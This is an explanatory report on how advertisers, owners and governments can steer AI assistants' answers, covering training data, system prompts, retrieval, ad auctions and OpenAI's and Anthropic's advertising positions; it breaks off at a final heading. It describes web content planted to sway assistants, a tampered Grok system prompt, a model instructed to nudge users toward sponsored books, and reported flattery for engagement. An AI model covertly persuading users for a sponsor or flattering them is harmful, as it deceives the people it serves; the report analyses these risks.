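# How advertisers, owners and governments can steer the answers of AI assistants

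## Who can steer an assistant's answer, and at what points

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, in which a language model answers people in conversation. The language model is a program that learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. A company then trained it further to behave as an assistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

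Steering means changing what an assistant says in order to serve someone other than the user. Advertisers want to be mentioned, the company's owners have views and other businesses that the answers could favor, and governments can make demands of both groups.

Two kinds of company shape an assistant's answer. The developer trains the model, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, Anthropic for Claude and xAI for Grok. The operator runs a product built on a model and writes the model's standing instructions. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but an electronics shop that pays to use OpenAI's model in its website's chat window is only an operator.

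When someone asks an assistant "Which laptop should I buy?", six things shape the reply: the training data, the post-training, the system prompt, the retrieval of documents, the generation of the text, and what the screen shows around it. Someone can intervene at each point, though not always the same person or organization. The training is finished before the user asks the question.

### Before the question: training data and post-training

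Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the open web. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the model with associations, including some about brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 product categories. The models most often answered Dell when told to name a laptop brand, Lenovo when asked to recommend one, and Apple when asked for a recommendation and then asked which one they would pick.

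That result required no payment. Parikh also tested models that had only been through pretraining and found a similar split. One of them continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples when given the opening words of advice about web browsers, and with Chrome in 10 when given the opening of a sentence about a well-known browser.

Developers choose the text a model is trained on, but anyone who publishes on the web can supply it, including governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models favour the government more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that questions in Chinese bring more positive answers about China's leaders than the same questions in English. The comparison across countries is a correlation, one of six studies from which the team concludes that state media control influences models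 through their training data. Exposure can be heavy in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media supply up to 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filters against Russian state propaganda, on the ground that Russian law has suppressed the competing views a web crawl would otherwise pick up. Filtering also steers the model's later answers, though in this case the developer disclosed it.

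A laptop maker that wanted to steer an assistant through its training data would fill the web with admiring reviews and wait. If this worked, the assistant would recommend the maker's laptops for sensible-sounding reasons, and neither the user nor, probably, the developer could tell where the preference came from. Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) gives June 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the model's release on 1 September. Even the newest page in that data therefore took about two months to reach a user.

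Post-training is the later training that gives a model its manner, values and refusals. The developer first trains the model to imitate example conversations, then commonly trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Parikh followed three openly documented models through these steps. Imitation left their brand choices mostly unchanged, but training on pairs moved them 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brands that the 102 models tend to pick. Yet the pairs hardly mention brands. Among 260,000 pairs for one of the models, Parikh's search for product advice found three in which the better answer named the favoured brand. Somebody could therefore read all of this training data and still not find why a model recommends a particular laptop. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the judging models, whose general preferences among answers may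 carry over. All three models come from one laboratory, so models from other developers may acquire their brand preferences differently.

Only the developer can intervene directly here, but in practice its owners, and any government with power over them, can act through it. A developer that also sold laptops could have its judges prefer answers that mention its own machines. Every product built on the resulting model would then favor those laptops, and there would be no instruction for anyone to find. Parikh did find this kind of bias for one product, AI assistants. Asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models name Claude in 92 percent of their answers, while other companies' models name it in 15 percent, though a model that has learned to call itself Claude might do so without anyone intending it. By contrast, Google's models recommend Google search and Chrome less often than other companies'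 models do.

Developers publish some of their aims for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money is curious about the paid plan, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. The models may not yet meet these aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior, and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or teach the wrong thing.

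### With the question: system prompt and retrieval

Before the laptop question, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, written in ordinary prose and usually hidden from the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, plausibly so that no customer takes a remark about rain as a forecast of delays.

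OpenAI's Spec gives the example of a shop called Acme, an operator (in OpenAI's terms, a "developer") that instructs its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. The Spec treats following this instruction as correct. On Acme's site, the assistant would therefore answer the laptop question with a laptop that Acme sells, and few customers would expect otherwise. If the same instruction were in a general assistant's system prompt, with a manufacturer's name in it, the assistant's advice would only appear independent.

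Both companies set limits. Askell and Carlsmith let an operator restrict or adjust what Claude does but not turn it against its users' basic interests, and they rule out deceiving users in ways the users would object to. Secretly favoring a sponsor's laptop would probably break that rule. OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The pledge covers OpenAI's own consumer products; the Spec encourages but does not require companies that rent the models to follow the same principles.

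An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Someone changed the prompt behind xAI's Grok at about 3:15 one morning in May 2025, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*. The bot then gave irrelevant political answers until xAI fixed it some hours later, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. Willison, who tracks the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps, spotted a quieter change, a new section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. He doubts that this was a coincidence. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a passage from the company's blog, for use when people ask why they are not talking to a stronger model. Publication helps but is incomplete because, by the model's own account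 to Willison, the instructions for tools such as web search sit in separate blocks outside the published text.

Retrieval means fetching web pages or other documents for the model to read before it answers. It doesn't always happen: when Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it about all 42 product categories, it searched for none of them. When retrieval does happen, it seems to matter a great deal. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which comes from Aiso Boost, a vendor in this market, measured how often GPT and Gemini mentioned a given brand. The rates were 2.8 and 3.8 percent when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search activity, and 49.0 and 58.4 percent when the answer cited the brand's own site but the assistant had not searched for the brand by name. Some of that gap may reflect reverse causation, since an assistant already likely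 to mention a brand has reason to open its site, but a difference of 40 to 49 points remained across repeated runs of the same question.

Outside publishers can influence answers most quickly through search results, because a page they alter today can affect the next answer that draws on it. Generative engine optimisation is the trade of writing or altering web content so that assistants cite or recommend it. For the laptop question, the assistant might read five reviews, two of them written by a manufacturer. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions inside search results as information, not commands. This deals with a page that orders the model to recommend something, but does less about a page that only praises it. The company that runs the search can also intervene. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes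 how an advertiser's bid could enter the score that ranks the documents. The user may see links to the pages the assistant used, but not to the pages that a bid pushed out.

### The reply: generation and the screen

The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. Whoever runs that software could change the probabilities. Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over single tokens or whole passages, but as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that disclosed an open auction for space inside the generated text.

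Suppose the brand name in the laptop answer has a 40 percent chance of being Lenovo and a 35 percent chance of being Dell. Dell could pay to have that order reversed in one user's reply without changing the next user's, and both users would see a normal sentence.

The last point is the material the product shows around the text, such as product cards, links and advertisements. The operator controls this space and can sell it, a government can order labels on it, and its contents can change with every reply. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's advertisements appear with a label below the response and come from systems separate from the chat model. If a labeled Dell advertisement appears under a reply that recommends a Lenovo, the advice is unchanged and the user can see that someone paid for the placement. Without labels, a user shown a row of laptops with the sponsored ones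 first couldn't tell which were sponsored.

### What counts as steering

Nobody need have steered an assistant that recommends a poor laptop. Qiu and Mei offer a definition of commercial influence that helps to sort the cases. They take the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π an intervention, such as a sponsor's line in the system prompt; do(∅) means nobody intervenes. If an assistant recommends a certain laptop in 30 of 100 tries without the line and in 70 with it, the influence is 40 percentage points. Qiu and Mei consider paid advertising, companies that favour their own products and outsiders who tamper with the inputs, but the same subtraction works equally well for measuring the influence of an owner's politics.

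Ordinary tailoring is a change in u or c. An assistant should recommend a different laptop to a student who mentions a small budget and long days away from a socket than to a film editor. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), models listed brands they had previously left out once the prompt described the buyer's goals and constraints. This tailoring serves the user, but an assistant that used the same details to work out which sales pitch would persuade the user would be steering.

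Unintended slant is part of the second term, the probability without any intervention. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), Chu and Hou gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models never recommended an invented brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) calls a systematic lean towards big brands "brand popularity bias" and cautions that a preference may also reflect a better product. The lean isn't uniform and seems to depend a lot on how one asks. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking* found very limited evidence of it, with models often omitting large brands altogether. The models Parikh tested drifted from market leaders towards specialist names.

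An error is a wrong reply, such as an invented battery life, that favours someone only by accident. In a single answer, it can look just like steering. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that an OpenAI engineer attributed advertisement-like replies to hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and argues that ruling out intent may be technically difficult.

Measuring how far an influence changed an answer requires knowing what the assistant would have said without it, which can be difficult. An operator can delete a sponsor's line and ask again, but there is often no untouched version to compare with when the influence comes from training, since a model without post-training is hardly an assistant. State media are a difficult case because a government that controls its press to manage its own citizens will also slant language models without intending to. Waight and colleagues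 conclude that states now have more reason to do this deliberately.

### Placement and persuasion

In sponsored placement, paid content appears beside, below or first among the results, while the assistant's own wording stays neutral. For example, a Dell might be listed first among several laptops, with its usual description. In sponsored persuasion, the assistant argues for a product in its own words because someone pays. For example, because Dell paid, the assistant might tell a student that the Dell is the one to get for long days away from a socket.

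Salvi and colleagues compared showing sponsored products first with also telling the model to promote them. They randomly marked a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let frequent e-book readers choose one. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first with their original descriptions, 26.8 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. When the researchers kept the same display but instructed the model to nudge people towards the sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one. The participants were not spending their own money, and somebody buying a laptop may be harder to persuade.

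Placing an ad requires control only over what the screen displays. Getting the assistant to argue for a product requires influencing the model, most simply through the system prompt, but also through post-training or during generation. Retrieval is harder to classify, because a bid that changes the order of the retrieved documents can change the assistant's wording even if no one asked it to argue for anything.

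### Where people disagree

Some hold that a company can sell advertising and keep it apart from the answers, so that advertisers affect only what is displayed alongside the answers. Others want no advertising in assistants at all, because they expect the income to influence the answers eventually; Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Still others think the views of owners and governments are the larger risk, because these can enter answers unlabeled, through training and system prompts. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist worry about both advertisers and owners. They ask whether an airline recommendation earned somebody a kickback, and whether a political answer carries the bias of the model's corporate owners. They want public agencies to build their own models. Another proposal is to let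 individuals run a model on their own machines and write the system prompt themselves.

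## The case that advertising can be kept apart from answers

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI says they do not affect ChatGPT's answers, a promise it calls "answer independence." Whether OpenAI can keep this promise depends partly on how it designed its advertising system.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI pays for the computing behind every reply, including replies to free users. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) argues that advertising helps fund the free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, and lets the company improve both. Without that money, OpenAI would presumably have to tighten usage limits or serve a weaker model, which would affect people who can't afford a more expensive plan. Free users can turn off the ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

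Advertising is also only part of OpenAI's income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls it "one pillar" of a business that also sells subscriptions, enterprise contracts and metered access to its models. Those customers pay for good answers. If OpenAI changed its models to favor a laptop maker, a bank that uses the same models would get worse answers too, and might leave. OpenAI would be risking a large source of income for the sake of a small one. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the company projects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, and its finance chief said that advertising was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season. That would make advertising roughly 6 percent of revenue, though the comparison is crude because the revenue figure covers a whole year and the advertising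 figure is a recent pace.

This argument is stronger for the underlying models than for the answers free users get. An instruction in the free plan's system prompt would steer only the people on that plan, and the bank would never see the difference.

OpenAI's main argument is about trust, which it calls its "North Star". People tell ChatGPT what they want, what they can spend and what constrains them, and advertisers pay to appear at that moment. If users came to believe that advertisers could buy answers, they would confide less or go elsewhere, and both the advertising space and the subscriptions would lose value. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) similarly predicts that the whole market will grow only if AI companies convince both users and advertisers that it is unbiased.

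The risk of losing users' trust gives OpenAI a good reason to avoid steering that users would notice, but a weaker reason to avoid steering that they wouldn't. A student who reads a sensible case for buying a Dell has no cause to trust ChatGPT any less. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. Those measures track how people react to the ads, so they would probably look much the same if the answers had shifted too subtly for anyone to notice.

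Ads beside the answer also seem to sell things, which supports OpenAI's case. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites a finding by the measurement company DV Rockerbox that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less per new customer through ChatGPT than it usually pays through paid search. OpenAI and its partners picked this success story, so it is weak evidence about the typical advertiser. But if labeled ads earn enough beside the answer, OpenAI has less reason to sell anything inside it.

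### What OpenAI promises, and who sees the ads

Under its principle of answer independence, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that each ad is labeled and visibly separate from the reply. Asad Awan of OpenAI used narrower wording in May, telling reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios. By Qiu and Mei's measure, OpenAI claims that ads have zero influence, so ChatGPT should be exactly as likely to recommend a Dell whether or not Dell has paid. The Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue for OpenAI supports the promise.

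The other principles concern privacy and control. Advertisers never receive anyone's chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But OpenAI's own advertising system does process the conversations, and during the first test it matched ads to the topic of the chat, to past chats and to the user's earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn off personalization, delete their advertising data and look up why they saw a particular ad.

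OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, but not to people on Plus, Pro, business or education plans. The first test covered only logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI excludes accounts whose listed or predicted age is under 18. It is unclear how this exclusion works for logged-out users, who have no account to check. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads.

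OpenAI also restricts which subjects ads can appear alongside. In February it kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, so a question about how to vote should bring up no sponsor. It said then that it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its October announcement describes a check on whether each conversation is suitable for ads, meant to keep them away from emotionally vulnerable people and other sensitive contexts.

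### From a test in one country to 89

OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, about six weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had halted the work with an internal "code red" order, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. The test opened in the United States on 9 February at $60 per thousand showings, with a $200,000 minimum commitment that kept small businesses out. Within six weeks annualized revenue passed $100 million, or about $2 million a week, and by late March more than 600 companies were advertising, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

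OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that in May the company opened a self-service tool and let advertisers pay per click. OpenAI currently advises them to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $4, an advertiser would pay the same as under the launch price if 15 in every thousand viewers clicked. Outside companies can help with the buying, but OpenAI still controls which ad appears where. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes the same arrangement for two firms whose software places ads across many websites.

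ChatGPT ads had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and a week later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 European countries. On 31 August OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $1 billion. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. That article gives the new total as 83 countries, which appears to be an error for 89, because it also says OpenAI added 26 countries to an earlier 63, and other coverage of OpenAI's announcement reports 89.

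The newest figure is from early December, after Cyber Monday, when Friar put the annualized rate at $3 billion. Peak shopping periods inflate annualized rates, so the pre-holiday figure of $2 billion, still twenty times the March figure, is probably a better guide.

Growth this fast both helps and hurts OpenAI's case. As the number of advertisers grows, each has less leverage over how OpenAI trains a model, and a single laptop maker among 100,000 customers has very little. But the argument from mixed income depends on advertising staying a modest share of OpenAI's total income. If that share rose from 6 percent to 30 percent, OpenAI would have much more to gain from conversations that drift towards shopping, whichever brand benefited.

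### How an ad gets below an answer

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI's engineers published *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a technical account listed on OpenAI's *Engineering* page. The next day, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described the ad system's design in some detail.

The student who has been asking ChatGPT about laptops has a small budget and spends long days away from a socket. The advertising system first turns this conversation into search queries, perhaps "light laptop long battery life". It also turns the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, computed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The embedding of an ad for a thin laptop with a big battery should therefore be close to that of the student's conversation, even if the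 two share few words. Comparing the conversation with every ad would take too long, so the system uses an index that quickly finds most of the nearest ones.

A language model then reads the chat and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as a custom model that interprets what the user wants across several turns. Unlike a keyword system, which would react to "battery", a model that has read the whole chat can also consider the budget, or the fact that the student ruled out a Mac ten minutes earlier.

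Advertisers can influence the match only indirectly. They supply the ad and the page it leads to, and OpenAI lets them add "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product would be relevant, though a hint doesn't guarantee that the ad will appear in them. Some advertisers can also list phrases they don't want their ads to appear next to.

The system then checks whether each candidate ad is eligible and relevant, and whether people are likely to engage with it. Other filters enforce OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting choices, spread each budget over time and remove duplicates. An auction among the remaining ads determines placement and price. EconoTimes states that a separate auction tool runs this step, not the language model, so the model does not set what advertisers pay. A final check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

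Finally, the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, text and image, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

### The auction, worked through

OpenAI tells advertisers that it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the ordinary second-price auction, which MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* notes is common in digital advertising, the highest bidder wins but pays roughly what the runner-up offered. The weighted kind multiplies each bid by a relevance score before it compares them. Suppose three laptop makers want the space below the student's answer:

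| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| C | $3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

B wins, although A offered more money. B pays the lowest price at which it would still have matched A's score:

price = (A's bid × A's relevance) / B's relevance = 2.0 / 0.7 ≈ $2.86

This is the textbook formula. OpenAI's guide for advertisers names the type of auction but doesn't give the actual formula, which may well contain other terms.

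The rule encourages B to bid what a click is worth to it. If that is $4, a bid of $3 would still win at $2.86, so B saves nothing by bidding less. A bid of $2.50 would score 1.75 and lose a click on which B would have made $1.14. Bidding $10 changes nothing in this auction, but against a stronger rival B could end up paying more than the click is worth. This reasoning doesn't hold exactly when an auction sells several places at once, and OpenAI has tested ad units that hold more than one advertiser.

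A more relevant ad can win with a lower bid. To beat B, A would have to bid more than $7 or produce an ad that scored above 0.56 for relevance. This gives the student some protection, since a rich advertiser with an unsuitable laptop has to pay heavily to have its ad shown.

How much protection the relevance score gives depends on what it measures. If it measures the predicted chance of a click, bid times relevance is the income OpenAI expects from showing the ad once. The score would then be the same whether people clicked an ad because it suited them or because it alarmed them. OpenAI says that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and that the auction is designed to maximize value for both advertisers and users. Since the system checks relevance and engagement separately, the real score probably combines the two.

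Whatever the formula, the bids settle only who gets the ad space, unlike in the auctions that researchers have designed for the text itself.

### How far the separation reaches

The design rules out the crudest kind of steering. OpenAI runs its advertising services, models and code apart from the system that generates ChatGPT's replies. A delay or breakdown on the advertising side doesn't hold up the answer, so the reply doesn't depend on the ad system, and no step requires a sponsor's name to enter the prompt. To insert a sponsor into the answers, an engineer would have to build a connection that, by OpenAI's account, doesn't exist.

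This is still OpenAI's account of its own system, and separate code cannot stop advertising from influencing answers through training. Suppose OpenAI had two candidate models of equal quality, and conversations with one led to more ad clicks, perhaps because it more often led users from a vague worry to something they could buy. If OpenAI chose that model because of the clicks, advertising would change the answers even with no link between the two systems. Answer independence as OpenAI words it would forbid this, but users would have to trust the company to comply because the architecture would not prevent it.

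Researchers could test part of the claim by using the free plan's ad-free option to ask ChatGPT the same questions many times with ads on and with ads off. The comparison should reveal any influence that depends on whether ads are showing, but not any that OpenAI had trained into a model used in both cases.

The separation is also only one-way, because the ads may not affect the answer but the conversation determines which ad appears. In OpenAI's illustration, ChatGPT gives tips for planning a potluck dinner and an ad for a grocer's enchilada kit appears underneath. With the student, the ad can address the budget and the battery seconds after ChatGPT has explained why both matter. If ChatGPT recommends a Lenovo and the ad below happens to be for the same Lenovo, the two will look like independent opinions that agree, even though one is a paid placement.

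Language models also increasingly help to word the ads, and one model writes the introduction. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now alter an advertiser's headline, resize its images, change the page it links to and translate its text. Choi (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, a Korean news report, adds that OpenAI is introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's text to the conversation. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) advises advertisers to explain who the product is for and when it may help.

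Together, these could make the text below the student's answer quite close to a personal sales pitch, though a labelled one, somewhere between sponsored placement and sponsored persuasion. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion influenced far more people than placement did, so it matters a good deal how neutral the introduction stays and how freely OpenAI rewrites the rest.

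OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September 2026. Only some US advertisers are taking part, according to Choi. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, ask about specifications, compare products and go on to the company's website. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from what the user discussed earlier.

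This format is designed to keep sponsored persuasion in the open. Strictly speaking, it leaves answer independence intact, because the agent's replies are not ChatGPT's answers. It may well help a user who wants detail about one company's products. But it relies on people keeping track of which assistant they are talking to. After half an hour with ChatGPT, the student has narrowed the choice to two laptops, clicks on the ad for one of them and asks again which would be better for lectures. The app is more or less the same, but the reply now comes from the seller's agent.

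OpenAI seems likely to keep moving in this direction. In its August announcement, it promised "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users in ChatGPT, and in advertising "native" usually means an ad that takes the form of the material around it. Ads are also spreading beyond the space below the reply. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI introduced picture ads, which it planned to test first while ChatGPT is generating an image. These ads carry a label and stay separate from the generated image.

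The narrow claim that nobody can pay to change ChatGPT's own text is believable. The design is consistent with it, and OpenAI would lose a lot by selling such changes. The broader claim that advertising doesn't affect users' decisions is much harder to defend, and OpenAI doesn't really make it to advertisers, who are paying to influence those decisions.

### Where other companies put their ads

Axios cites a forecast from the research firm eMarketer that AI search will take 13.6 percent of US spending on search ads in 2029, up from 0.7 percent, with much of the growth coming from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Companies have drawn the line between ads and answers in different places. The ad formats below date from 2023 to early 2026, so some may have changed since.

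Microsoft went first, putting ads in its Bing chatbot, now Copilot, in 2023. Google put labeled ads inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, in 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search, a year later. An ad inside a generated summary is closer to the answer than an ad below the summary. Amazon added sponsored products to its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, but its shoppers already know that the assistant belongs to a store.

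Since December 2025, Meta has used what people discuss with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Meta can therefore earn money from users' questions while keeping the assistant's answers free of advertising.

In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which, taken at face value, is the opposite of answer independence. Perplexity, a search assistant, tried a compromise in late 2024. It sold brands sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared beside its answers, but wrote the replies to those questions itself. By February 2026 it was phasing out the ads because it worried that users would stop believing its answers.

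## The case that assistants should carry no advertising

A person can believe everything OpenAI says about its advertising system and still object to ads in assistants, on the grounds that advertising income changes a company over the years. A company that depends on this income has a reason to change what it trains its models to do, to keep people talking longer and to make ad labels less noticeable, even if ads don't affect its assistant's answers today.

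### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic, which has turned down advertising revenue, makes this argument in *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026. It promises that Claude's users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies or place products in them. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would consider causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with advertising would also consider whether it could sell the user something. Helping and selling often lead to the same advice, since some people do need a new mattress, but the user can't tell from the reply which aim produced it.

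Anthropic also objects to ads that stay outside the answer, because they reward the company for time spent in the app. At ChatGPT's launch price of $60 per thousand showings, each ad shown brought in 6 cents. A conversation that settled the sleep question at once might show one ad and earn 6 cents, while a longer one that showed five ads would earn 30 cents, even though the shorter one may well be more useful.

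Anthropic's promise still stood in the autumn. The share registration it filed on 26 October contains no advertising tier and no sign of a plan for one, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The company earned the $16.3bn in the first half of the year from subscriptions and metered use of its models. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* also reports that Anthropic rules out ads, but suggests that the stock market listing and the company's heavy financial commitments could test the policy. Anthropic has not guaranteed that the policy will last, and says in its statement that it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach.

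The wider case against advertising combines three claims: companies loosen their rules over time, advertising income affects training, and companies will exploit what people confide. Each claim needs different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

### Drift over time

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ad test began, and explained why in a New York Times essay, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. She says in the essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, that she doesn't consider ads immoral and expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She worries that later ones won't, because the business OpenAI is building will give it strong reasons to override its own rules.

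Hitzig's precedent is Facebook, which once promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public. She blames gradual pressure from advertising. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* uses the example of Google, arguing that its search engine now suits the company's needs better than its users'. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, typically 80 to 90 percent of its revenue.

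Ad labels can become harder to notice without anyone planning it. Suppose a product team has a quarterly revenue target and finds that a slightly paler label brings 2 percent more clicks. The change is small and no user complains, so the team adopts it, and next quarter's test starts from the paler label. Anthropic describes a similar general process, in which advertising tends to expand once it is part of revenue targets and product planning.

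Two famous cases don't establish a general rule, and critics naturally pick companies where things went badly. Perplexity, by contrast, withdrew its ads. OpenAI still relies on advertising far less than Google does, for roughly 6 percent of its revenue. But OpenAI has already changed its mind about ads once. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) notes that Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and links the change to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. If financial pressure can reverse a company's opinion of ads, it can presumably also weaken the conditions the company sets on them.

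### Pressure on training

Developers compare many versions of a model before they release one. If they judge versions partly by how often people come back, or how much a conversation earns, they will favor those that do well on that measure, even if no sponsor's name appears anywhere. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies about sleep suggest something to buy, and each new version raises this share by a tenth of its previous value. After ten versions the share would be 52 percent, though most users wouldn't have noticed any single increase.

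Anthropic adds that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set in training affect behavior, so a commercial goal could have unintended effects. Parikh found an unexplained shift in brand choices after post-training, which makes this plausible.

Hitzig thinks the pressure to increase engagement may already be affecting assistants. She cites reports that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, and thinks it probably does so by making the model more flattering. This evidence is secondhand, and although it supports her concern, it also weakens her case against ads. If a company trained for engagement before it had any ads, refusing ads would not remove the temptation to do so.

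The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights stresses that, without the training data, users cannot tell whether someone has adjusted an assistant's answers to favor a product. It asks regulators to require regular independent audits, forbid paid influence over replies, and make companies separate the staff who optimize ads from the staff who align the models. It also doubts that advertisers will stay content with ads in a labeled box, and quotes OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, who suggested in January that users would soon be able to ask an ad questions. OpenAI's test of Sponsored Agents has since made this possible.

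None of these sources shows that OpenAI has trained a model for advertising income, a practice its published rules forbid. The claim about training rests on incentives and on how hard a breach would be to detect.

### Exploiting what people confide

An assistant that carries ads could exploit its users even if its answers stayed neutral and its ads were clearly labelled. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God. Hitzig argues that they did so partly because they thought it had no agenda. They wrote much of this before there were any ads. She fears that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

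OpenAI's privacy rules stop advertisers from reading conversations, but advertisers don't need to read them if OpenAI's system matches ads to conversations for them. The ban on ads near sensitive subjects works only if the system recognizes those subjects, and a question may not reveal them. For example, someone whose marriage is ending may ask only about mattresses. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a model could recognize sensitive subjects reliably across billions of personal questions.

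Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which language models inferred people's political affiliation, employment status and education from only the ads they had been shown. A year of conversations must reveal far more. An assistant can also use what it knows in a dialogue, answering each doubt as the user raises it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials, which found that AI changed people's attitudes and behavior about as well as humans did. All this concerns what a company could do, and Hitzig gives no example of OpenAI using a confided fear to sell something.

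### Auctions over the text itself

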